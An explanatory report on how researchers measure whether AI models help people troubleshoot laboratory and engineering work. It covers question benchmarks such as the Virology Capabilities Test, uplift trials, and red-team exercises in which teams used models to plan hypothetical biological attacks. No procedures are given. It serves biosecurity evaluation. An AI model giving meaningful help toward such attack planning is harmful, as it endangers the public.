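# Measuring whether AI helps people troubleshoot: trials, benchmarks and red-team exercises in laboratory and engineering work

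## What uplift and troubleshooting mean, and why a single answer may mislead

Troubleshooting means finding out why a machine, program or experiment has failed and getting it to work. People now describe some of these failures to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and get suggestions for what to try. Researchers test whether the suggestions help in two basic ways. In a one-shot test, they give the model a written question about a failure and grade its single answer. In an uplift trial, they assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare the two groups' results. Several other methods fall between these two. In red-team exercises, people play an adversary to see what a model would help them do. In agentic benchmarks, the model itself takes several steps with files or tools, and in some tests a second AI model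 plays the person who needs help.

A one-shot test is cheap and anyone can repeat it on the next model, while a trial is slower and more expensive but measures how people perform. Their results can differ. Models outscore experts on written troubleshooting questions, yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain when novices used such models in a laboratory. Understanding this difference requires knowing what AI help is being compared with and how people fix things in practice.

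### Uplift depends on the alternative

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some other definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, ties the word to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, means the improvement of one model version over another, measured without human participants.

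Two formulas turn the comparison into a number. Write p(AI) for the share of the AI group that succeeds and p(alt) for the share of the comparison group that does:

- risk difference = p(AI) − p(alt)
- risk ratio = p(AI) ÷ p(alt)

The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event being counted is usually a bad one, but here the event is success. Suppose that 40 novices try to repair a radio with an AI model's help and 12 (30%) succeed. The table compares this result with those of four invented groups of 40.

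| What the comparison group has | Successes | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook | 4 (10%) | +20 points | 3.0 |
| The internet | 8 (20%) | +10 points | 1.5 |
| An older AI model | 11 (27.5%) | +2.5 points | 1.09 |
| An expert colleague | 18 (45%) | −15 points | 0.67 |

The same AI model triples the success rate, barely changes it or lowers it, depending on the row. Comparison groups in real studies vary about as much. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. Interviewees described comparison groups with basic internet search, with other software and with human experts. "It's always relative to something," said one, who pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived.

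Comparing each new model with an older one, as in the older-model row, can hide a large cumulative increase, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If four successive models each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2 over the one before, each comparison shows a modest gain, but the last model's rate is more than double the original (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The baseline in the internet row can also shift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now build AI into their results, so an "internet only" group may get AI help without asking for it. Participants can also consult a chatbot at home after hours. If that help is useful, it narrows the measured gap even though the model is as useful as before. An easy task has a similar effect. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based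 uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that a study cannot find uplift if most of the comparison group finishes anyway. When 80% succeed without AI, for instance, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.25, even if everyone with AI succeeds.

The two formulas also diverge when success is rare. Rises from 2% to 4% and from 50% to 52% both add two successes per hundred people, but the risk ratio is 2 in the first case and 1.04 in the second. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

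With 40 people in a group, chance can affect the result considerably, so researchers report a range with their estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if the study were repeated many times. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a starting assumption about which values are plausible. For the internet row, the confidence interval on the risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. This range includes 1, which means no effect, so a researcher would report "no significant difference". But if one starts by treating all success rates as equally plausible, the same data give a probability of roughly 84% that the AI group's true success rate is higher. "Not significant" here means that the study was too small to tell, though readers often take it to mean that the AI made no difference.

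Governments and developers care about these details because they have tied decisions to them. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers have committed to risk thresholds in documents such as Responsible Scaling Policies and Frontier Safety Frameworks. In biology, the worry is that a model could give novices meaningful help with dangerous work, and researchers test for this with safer tasks that need similar skills. Many of the thresholds are vague about the details that change the answers in the table. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says they use "ambiguous language about increasing human capabilities" and don't specify whether the people in the comparison already have AI. It offers a reporting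 template that covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its interval, the alternative and the period of study, so that a regulator could at least see which row of the table a result belongs to.

### The troubleshooting loop

In 1974, Jens Rasmussen and a colleague, Jensen, analysed 40 records of electronics technicians talking aloud as they looked for faults. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) reports that in ordinary workshop conditions the technicians seldom reasoned from how the particular instrument worked. They took a rapid series of measurements along the signal's path, judged each one separately, and kept to their familiar routine even where thinking carefully about the readings could have led to a short cut. They reasoned more carefully when taking a measurement was unpleasant or risky. When checks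 are easy to make, a skilled person may therefore do better by making many of them than by reasoning out a diagnosis.

Three decades later, *Learning to Troubleshoot* (Jonassen and Hung, 2006) brought the research together and described troubleshooting as iterative and recursive. Put simply, the troubleshooter notes a symptom, thinks of possible causes, checks one, makes a repair and retests. If the retest fails, the troubleshooter has a new symptom and starts again, sometimes with a changed idea of what the problem is. Experienced people save time by matching the symptom to a case they remember, while novices more often work on parts of the system at random. Neither group tends to question its first picture of the problem, though experts quickly drop a wrong hypothesis once a test contradicts it.

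Take a home-made thermometer: a temperature sensor, three wires and a small programmable board with a display. The display reads zero.

In the first round, the possible causes include a missing power supply, a broken wire, a dead sensor and a mistake in the program. A voltmeter shows no voltage across the sensor's supply pins. The owner finds a loose power wire, pushes it back in and retests. The sensor now has power, but the display still reads zero.

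That combination is a new symptom, and it starts the second round. The owner divides the circuit in half and measures at the sensor's output, where the meter shows 0.7 volts. The sensor works, so the fault must be further along. The meter shows no voltage at the far end of the signal wire, because the wire has broken inside its insulation. Once the owner replaces the wire, the voltage reaches the board and the display reads zero.

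By the third round, only the board and its program could still be at fault. The program reads input 2, which is connected to ground, while the signal arrives at input 1. The owner corrects the input number in the program. The display then shows 21 degrees, and the reading rises when a finger touches the sensor.

If an examiner turned this into a one-shot question, they would see only the first symptom, the model's list of causes and perhaps the first check it proposed. "Make sure the sensor has power" would rightly earn full marks, because it is what experience suggests. *Investigating the role of model-based reasoning while troubleshooting an electric circuit* (Dounas-Frazer, Van De Bogart and colleagues, 2016) uses the same example, in which a zero output prompts students to look at the power connections. But the examiner would not see any of the meter readings, repairs and retests, or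 anything from rounds two and three.

Dounas-Frazer and colleagues also gave eight pairs of physics students an amplifier circuit with two planted faults, a resistor of the wrong value and a defective amplifier chip, so that the students would have to go round the troubleshooting loop more than once. Replacing the resistor alone did not change the output. All eight pairs found and replaced the resistor first, six of them during their initial inspection, before they had looked at the output. Seven pairs then replaced the chip and repaired the circuit. Most needed 40 to 45 minutes, and five pairs made unnecessary or mistaken changes along the way. If the researchers had asked only which component was wrong and accepted the resistor as the answer, every pair would have passed while its circuit still didn't work.

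A trial that records only the final result leaves out how people reached it. Romeo and Olewnik (2025), in *Troubleshooting in Engineering Education*, reviewed 52 papers and found that about half assessed people by whether they corrected the fault, and a quarter by how long they took. They argue that researchers can learn little from these measures about where people got into difficulty or which stages they handled well before failing. They recommend asking participants to think aloud and recording each hypothesis as it comes up.

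### How one score can point both ways

The following calculation uses hypothetical figures to show how much a one-shot score can differ from the results over several rounds.

A model that scores poorly on a test can still be useful to someone who can try several of its suggestions. Suppose that its advice is right 40% of the time. A person who can try four suggestions fails only if all four are wrong, so if the tries are independent, the chance of success is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

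But independence is a strong assumption. A model that misunderstands a fault may well repeat the same mistake in new words, and if it always does, success stays at 40% even after four tries. In an intermediate case, a model always fails on half of all faults and is right 80% of the time on the other half. Its one-shot score is again 40%, but four tries bring success in just under 50% of cases. Three models with the same one-shot score would therefore give users success rates of 87%, 50% and 40% after four tries.

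Testing single answers can also overstate how much advice helps with a task whose stages must all go right. If advice is right 80% of the time and people get one try at each stage, they will complete five stages in only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases. If they can notice a failed stage and try it once more, with independent advice, the figure rises to 82%. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether people can detect a failure at once or only at the end, and on how many attempts time and materials allow.

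The same sums can increase or reduce uplift. If advice from a model is right 80% of the time and advice from the internet is right 70% of the time, the risk ratio is 1.14 for a single step but 1.95 for five steps without retries (0.8⁵ ÷ 0.7⁵). Retries reduce the ratio. If the model is right 40% of the time and the internet 30%, the ratio falls from 1.33 on the first try to 1.15 after four. A small advantage on a question test could therefore become a large one in a long procedure, or shrink in a task that people can attempt repeatedly.

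### Tacit knowledge and elicitation

The arithmetic treats advice as right or wrong and assumes that people can carry out correct advice, but they often lack the tacit knowledge to do so. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to handle a delicate sample without contaminating it. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that in biology, lack of skill is often a greater barrier for an untrained person than lack of knowledge. They therefore distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which shows in a written plan, from what they call real uplift, which shows in what a person can do at the bench.

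Even skilled troubleshooters struggle to explain how they do it. Rasmussen studied operators who talked aloud while starting up power stations. They described the plant's state and their own actions but said very little about how they decided what to do. They gave more detail only when a task was unfamiliar. Jonassen and Hung cite research in which experts easily chose what to do but had much more trouble stating explicit rules for their choices. Language models learn largely from text, so they may lack some of this knowledge, although a good written explanation can surely convey part of it.

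The other difficulty is elicitation, which means using prompts, images and follow-up questions to get the best help a model can give. If the thermometer's owner types "it reads zero", the model will probably give a general list of causes. A message such as "0.7 volts at the sensor, nothing at the board" nearly locates the broken wire already. To write that message, the owner needs a voltmeter, some idea of where to put it and the judgement that the reading matters, and a novice may have none of these. In a one-shot test, the person who writes the question has usually done this work already.

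Uplift also depends on how skilled people are at using AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used such a tool, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another complained that people mix up how well someone can use AI for a task today and how well they would use the same model in a few years, after becoming much better at it. A trial with present-day novices measures the first, but the second is often what matters for decisions about releasing a model.

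## Question tests of laboratory troubleshooting

The main example of a one-shot test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment or what to do next. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published it in April 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety produced the test. Several AI developers now report scores on it when they release a model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public benchmarks in biology.

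### How virologists wrote the questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team tried to capture tacit knowledge. The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts then edited each question in a double-blind review. People from outside the field tried to answer the questions using web searches, and the team dropped any that they got right. It also excluded questions on general molecular and cell biology methods and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

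The questions can also be open-ended, but the scores people usually quote come from a select-all-that-apply format. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model reads a detailed laboratory scenario followed by four to ten statements and must select every true one. It gets no credit for a question if it misses a true statement or selects a false one.

Guessing rarely earns credit under this rule. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024. But the rule can also give low scores to people who know a good deal. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get full credit on only 26% of six-statement questions (0.8⁶).

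For a human baseline, SecureBio had 36 virologists answer subsets of the questions matched to their declared specialties. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the announcement of the test, reports that the virologists could use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the full set. SecureBio also made a fairer comparison by scoring o3 on each virologist's own subset, and o3 did better than 94% of them.

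If every question had six statements and the judgements were independent, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean they judged about 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean it judged about 87% correctly. So although o3's score was about twice the experts', its advantage on any single statement was probably much smaller.

The all-or-nothing rule partly explains why specialists did so badly on their own subjects. SecureBio's further explanation is that each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, which individual experts were worse at identifying than the team had expected. Models may be good at it because they learn from papers, patents and online forums in which many specialists have written down parts of what they know. Some of the keys may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and such cases are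 hard to settle when experts set the standard. Faulty keys would lower the models' scores too, so they wouldn't by themselves explain the models' lead.

### Scores in 2026

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, and scores have risen a long way since. The highest score that a developer has reported for its own model is 67.4%, for Grok 4.6 in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, up from 65.5% for Grok 4.5. OpenAI reports 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61%, close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and far above the expert baseline, which SecureBio now puts at 21.6%.

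These figures are not quite comparable, because testers handle refusals differently. Developers train models to decline some biology requests, and a refusal scores zero unless the tester adjusts for it. OpenAI publishes the unadjusted score and an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct; the upper bound for GPT-6 Astra is 63.1%. SecureBio excludes refused questions. SpaceXAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products.

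The scoring method can change a result by several points. The gap between OpenAI's two figures implies that GPT-6 Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those, as SecureBio does, gives a score of 55.8 ÷ 92.7, or 60%. The same answers can therefore score 56%, 60% or 63%. The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. With 322 questions, a 95% confidence interval extends about five points either way. Ranking the top models on these numbers would be unwise, but none of the adjustments comes close to closing the gap with the experts.

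SecureBio's independent testing gives some support to the developers' figures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% with refusals excluded, close to the 60% that OpenAI's numbers imply. SecureBio also wrote a second version of the test that makes it harder to find the right statements without understanding the experiment. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on that version, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If the models had relied heavily on such shortcuts in the original, their scores would probably have been lower on the second version.

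### The AI Security Institute's text and image questions

A weakness of the Virology Capabilities Test is that virologists, who know which details matter, wrote the questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), includes one set of text questions and another that imitates how a novice would ask for help.

The text questions cover common problems in experimental work, from setting up an experiment to checking whether it has succeeded. They are open-ended, so the model has to produce its own answer instead of choosing among statements. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that the Institute tested beat them. The best scored almost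 90% higher than the experts in relative terms, which from a baseline of 44% means an absolute score of a little over 80%.

Other language models grade these answers, which makes it practical to run each test ten times per model. This could also bias the scores, since graders might give higher scores to answers written the way models write. The Institute says that checking its automatic graders is a significant focus of its work.

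The Institute based the image questions on problems a novice would meet while following a written protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), such as contamination or an equipment reading they can't interpret. Each question pairs a picture with text written as if by a novice seeking advice. The expert baselines were 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks that the Institute does not name. Until shortly before the report, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could have given. They first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, about a year later than on the text questions.

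Images probably don't explain the delay, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median virologist on a test in which two-thirds of the questions include an image. The novice's vaguer wording may have made the Institute's questions harder for models, which would matter a good deal for predicting uplift. But the two tests also differ in subject, format and choice of experts, so their results can't isolate the effect of wording.

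### OpenAI's four tests

OpenAI uses question tests to help decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company hypothesizes that a lack of wet-lab skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It therefore runs four tests of these skills and compares each score with a threshold taken from experts' results.

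| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 322, select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 60, four choices | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

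OpenAI runs SecureBio's 322 questions under the name Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology. The threshold for this test, as for ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench, is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores.

FutureHouse, an AI-for-science organisation, wrote the original ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. The organisation took common published protocols, introduced a serious error into each, described the result of following the faulty version, and asked how to fix the protocol. OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to a short-answer format, which is harder and closer to real use, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience.

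A model may have seen the correct version of a published protocol in training. It could then find the error by noticing which step differs from that version, without working out why the experiment failed. To avoid this problem, known as contamination, OpenAI asked scientists to write out protocols they had used themselves for TroubleshootingBench. Anyone who had adapted a protocol from a publication had to alter at least several steps significantly. The scientists then wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols. They introduced subtle or realistic mistakes in how someone carried out the work and described the failure that followed. Twelve other experts with PhDs provided the baseline.

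OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, also kept the Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting questions unpublished. They meant the tacit-knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field, who would have to track down a paper's authors or know the right people. They wanted the troubleshooting questions to be answerable only by someone who had tried the protocol. The 80% threshold is based on the experts' most common answer to each question, so it can't be compared with a percentile of individual scores.

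In this last test, whether GPT-6 Astra passes depends on how refusals are scored. Its plain score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, well under the threshold. The adjusted score also counts as correct 16 questions that it refused or answered only in part, which raises it above the threshold. Leaving those 16 out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, still a pass. This assumes that they were no harder than the other questions, which nobody can check from the scores.

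ProtocolQA is the only one of the four tests on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falls short of the threshold, although models should do best against experts on this test if they owe their scores mainly to remembering published protocols. Yet SpaceXAI reports 79.6% for Grok 4.6, and 87.0% for the older Grok 4.5, on a test with the same name. The two companies' flagship models are 38 points apart on ProtocolQA, compared with about 12 points on the virology questions. Differences in the instructions, the grading or the tools available could contribute. SpaceXAI describes the task as identifying the single most important mistake in a protocol, whereas OpenAI describes it as saying how to fix the procedure.

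Model reports often lack the details that would explain such a gap. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked recent reports against the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as "High" because it passes three of the four thresholds after the adjustment, and calls this a precaution that wet-lab uplift studies might eventually change. It also thinks two of the tests, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting and TroubleshootingBench, may be near saturation, where better models no longer score higher, and is considering retiring them. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still include TroubleshootingBench, ProtocolQA Open-Ended and a virology troubleshooting test, but no test named Tacit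 Knowledge and Troubleshooting.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card reports results on Labwork Bench, a newer private test that uses proprietary wet-lab protocols for purposes ranging from troubleshooting to optimisation. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

### From a written answer to a working experiment

Question tests are easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparison. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are the only evaluations that people can easily compare over time and across companies. Comparisons over time work well when one organisation does all the testing, which is how SecureBio and the AI Security Institute could say when models overtook experts. The two ProtocolQA results suggest more caution about comparing companies.

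The expert baselines are valuable too, because without them 44% on the virology questions would look like a failing grade. But the baselines often depend on few people. When 12 experts take a test, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best three or so, and a different 12 might have set a noticeably different threshold.

The model also works alone in these tests, so outscoring an expert doesn't demonstrate uplift. A model could outscore every virologist and still be of little help to a user who can't describe the problem or act on the answer. Researchers have since given novices some of the same questions to answer with AI help, which comes closer to measuring uplift.

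As in the thermometer example, the question writer has already described the problem. In TroubleshootingBench, for instance, the writer puts the mistake in the description of the procedure. A novice who mishandled a sample without noticing would tell the model that they had followed the protocol. The model would have to suspect the mistake from the result alone, or ask about it. In the select-all format, the writer also supplies the possible explanations, so the model doesn't have to think of them.

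SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where they would get stuck without an expert, and that the test covers the problems found there. This seems right about vocabulary and background knowledge, but less convincing about mistakes that the beginner doesn't know they have made. The AI Security Institute's image questions partly address this problem, because a photograph can contain a clue that the person who took it missed, though someone still has to photograph the right thing.

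The tests also don't measure whether the advice works when someone carries it out, or whether people would consult the model in the first place. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a model that matched them on such questions would make them more productive, almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using language models in their work at the time. The AI Security Institute reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, though this may be partly because people who are doing well find more to ask about.

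Finally, the model doesn't see the results of acting on its answers, which can make its score too low or too high. A model that selects the true cause of a failure along with a false one gets zero on the Virology Capabilities Test, but a researcher with enough material to check both would find the fault. A short-answer test can score a model too high by giving full marks for finding one planted error, when a real experiment might have a second, as the physics students' amplifier did.

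## Red-team exercises and expert trials that score written plans

The studies in this section test people working with a model, rather than the model answering alone. Researchers set a task with many steps, such as a laboratory procedure. Some participants get an AI model and the internet, and others get only the internet. They work for hours or weeks, ask as many follow-up questions as they like, and hand in a written plan. Experts then score the plan against a rubric, which lists the criteria a workable plan should meet. Nobody carries out the plan, so researchers can cover subjects that would be too dangerous to test in the lab.

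### Two studies from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team exercise that RAND ran with AI models from summer 2023. Researchers in teams of three played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had one of two AI models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

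Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed each plan before settling on a final score, and whoever had given it the lowest mark spoke first. RAND then combined the biological score b and the operational score o into one measure:

- viability = √(b × o)

The viability score is the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, which penalises a plan that is weak on one side. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, giving a viability score of 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

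Teams with AI averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without it. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The individual team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 on a baseline of 3.5 would be considerable, so the study could not rule out useful uplift. No plan came close to "satisfactory", a band that starts at 7.

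Team composition seemed to matter more than access to a model. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with AI access, to one scenario. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of language-model specialists, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attribute that score to the team's careful reading of published papers rather than its use of the model. They also note that its plan did not go through the formal discussion among experts, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. That drop is more than twice the measured difference between teams with and without AI.

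OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, in which 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course worked individually. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone had five hours for five separate research tasks, and the typical participant finished in about three. An expert scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

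The accuracy score ran from 1 to 10 and measured whether an answer included every key step. Anyone who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced ones in that part of the task, because a real attempt would already have failed. GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for multiple comparisons, though OpenAI notes that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 while the students had the standard one, so expertise may not explain why the experts gained more.

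Completeness scores, which measure how many of the necessary details an answer included, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI was unsure how to interpret this, because language models write long answers, whereas people searching the web often leave out details they found and even consider important. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what people wrote down rather than what they had learned.

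Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's study and another experiment from the same months had such extensive limitations that they were more useful for shaping later research than as definitive findings. Model refusals also affected some of the studies in this section.

### Novices with 4.7 times the odds

Clearer evidence of uplift came at the end of 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute found that the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for novices who used frontier models as for novices who used the internet alone. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

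Odds are not the same as the success rates in the risk ratio. If p is the share of people who succeed, then:

- odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The Institute reports the finding in a single sentence, without the two success rates, the group sizes or the time limit. Quite different success rates could give the same odds ratio, as these invented ones show.

| Succeed with the internet alone | Succeed with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | Risk ratio |
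|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

In the first row, more than nine in ten novices with AI still fail. In the last row, most novices with AI succeed, although AI less than doubles the success rate.

The Institute scores protocols that models write by themselves on a ten-point rubric, where any score below five means that an essential component is missing. To check the rubric, it arranged laboratory tests of selected AI-written protocols, which confirmed that the protocols were feasible. This is good evidence that a high-scoring protocol can work, but it supports the novice result less directly, because the Institute describes the check only for protocols written by AI, and a few successes don't show how often the rubric passes a protocol that would fail. A protocol that works for experienced laboratory staff might also be too difficult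 for the novice who wrote it.

Grading is a further source of error. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the Institute automates grading. A language model works up the rubric one level at a time and stops at the first requirement that the plan fails to meet. It does this ten times for each plan, and the plan receives the median score. The Institute tested the method on a harmless task, genetically modifying petunias, and asked human experts to regrade a small sample of the plans that the automatic grader had passed. The experts marked down more than 70% of them. Often the grader had accepted a generic description of a component where the rubric required a specific name. Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether the missing name would matter much to someone doing the work, which is the kind of question a laboratory check can settle.

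### PhD-level biologists working with Claude

By mid-2025, few developers were publishing trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it covers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans.

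In another series of Anthropic trials, PhD-level biologists write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with the model, gives results for that model and two earlier ones. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview continues the series. Its rubric has 96 points and 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

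| Model | Mean score with AI (maximum 1) | Ratio to internet-only score | Mean critical failures with AI (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.64 | 1.73 | 4.3 |

The 1.97-fold uplift for Opus 4.5 compares average scores, so it doesn't mean twice as many people succeeded. In the Mythos Preview trial, nobody wrote a complete protocol, although the group with AI scored significantly higher than the internet-only group (0.64 against 0.37).

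The groups were small. In the first trial, ten people used Opus 4.5 and 11 had only the internet. In the second, 12 used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours, spread over four days in the first trial and three in the second. Another group of ten, using the newer Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the Opus 4.5 group. Chance or the shorter schedule could explain this as easily as the model could.

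Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the average score fell slightly even though critical failures fell by about a quarter. The 96-point rubric rewards many details that would not decide the outcome, so the number of critical failures is probably the better guide to whether a protocol could work. Claude Mythos 5, a later model, scored below Mythos Preview on another written task, a virology planning task that models do alone. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric gave points for.

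Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic named two results that it would treat as an important signal of greater capability: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The model narrowly missed the first, with a mean score of 0.67 when it needed about 0.68. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set a stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The model averaged 4.3, which missed this threshold by a wide margin but would have met the old one.

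A reasonable argument supports the change. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, a group averaging 4.5 failures per protocol would avoid all of them in fewer than 1% of protocols, while a group averaging 1.8 would do so in 15%. Anthropic had also said in advance that its thresholds were very conservative and might change. Still, someone who read only that both models fell below the threshold would not know that the threshold had changed.

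Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols the biologists wrote with the same model. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could write alone. If so, the trial mostly measured the quality of the model's own plan, as a long one-shot test would.

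Anthropic's mid-2026 card for Mythos 5 no longer lists the protocol-writing trial among its biological evaluations. In one of the exercises it does list, five teams of three people wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario, and graders found critical gaps in all five. In another, six biologists each worked with a language-model specialist for 16 hours on a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist, and Anthropic concludes that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But every team had AI, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it or how long the work would have taken.

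Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it now focuses on whether the models can replace experts or speed up their work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model's chemical and biological risk, urges the company to expand its evaluations with human participants.

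### What a plan's score tells us about troubleshooting

People writing a plan can do some troubleshooting by asking the model what might go wrong, spotting a contradiction and revising the draft, but writing doesn't produce a reading or a failed result that might surprise them. The owner of the faulty thermometer could have written an excellent repair plan (check the power, then the wire, then the program) without touching a voltmeter. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think the ability to troubleshoot a failed experiment is likely to be a major bottleneck, so they doubt that scores on written tasks predict how much a model would help in a laboratory.

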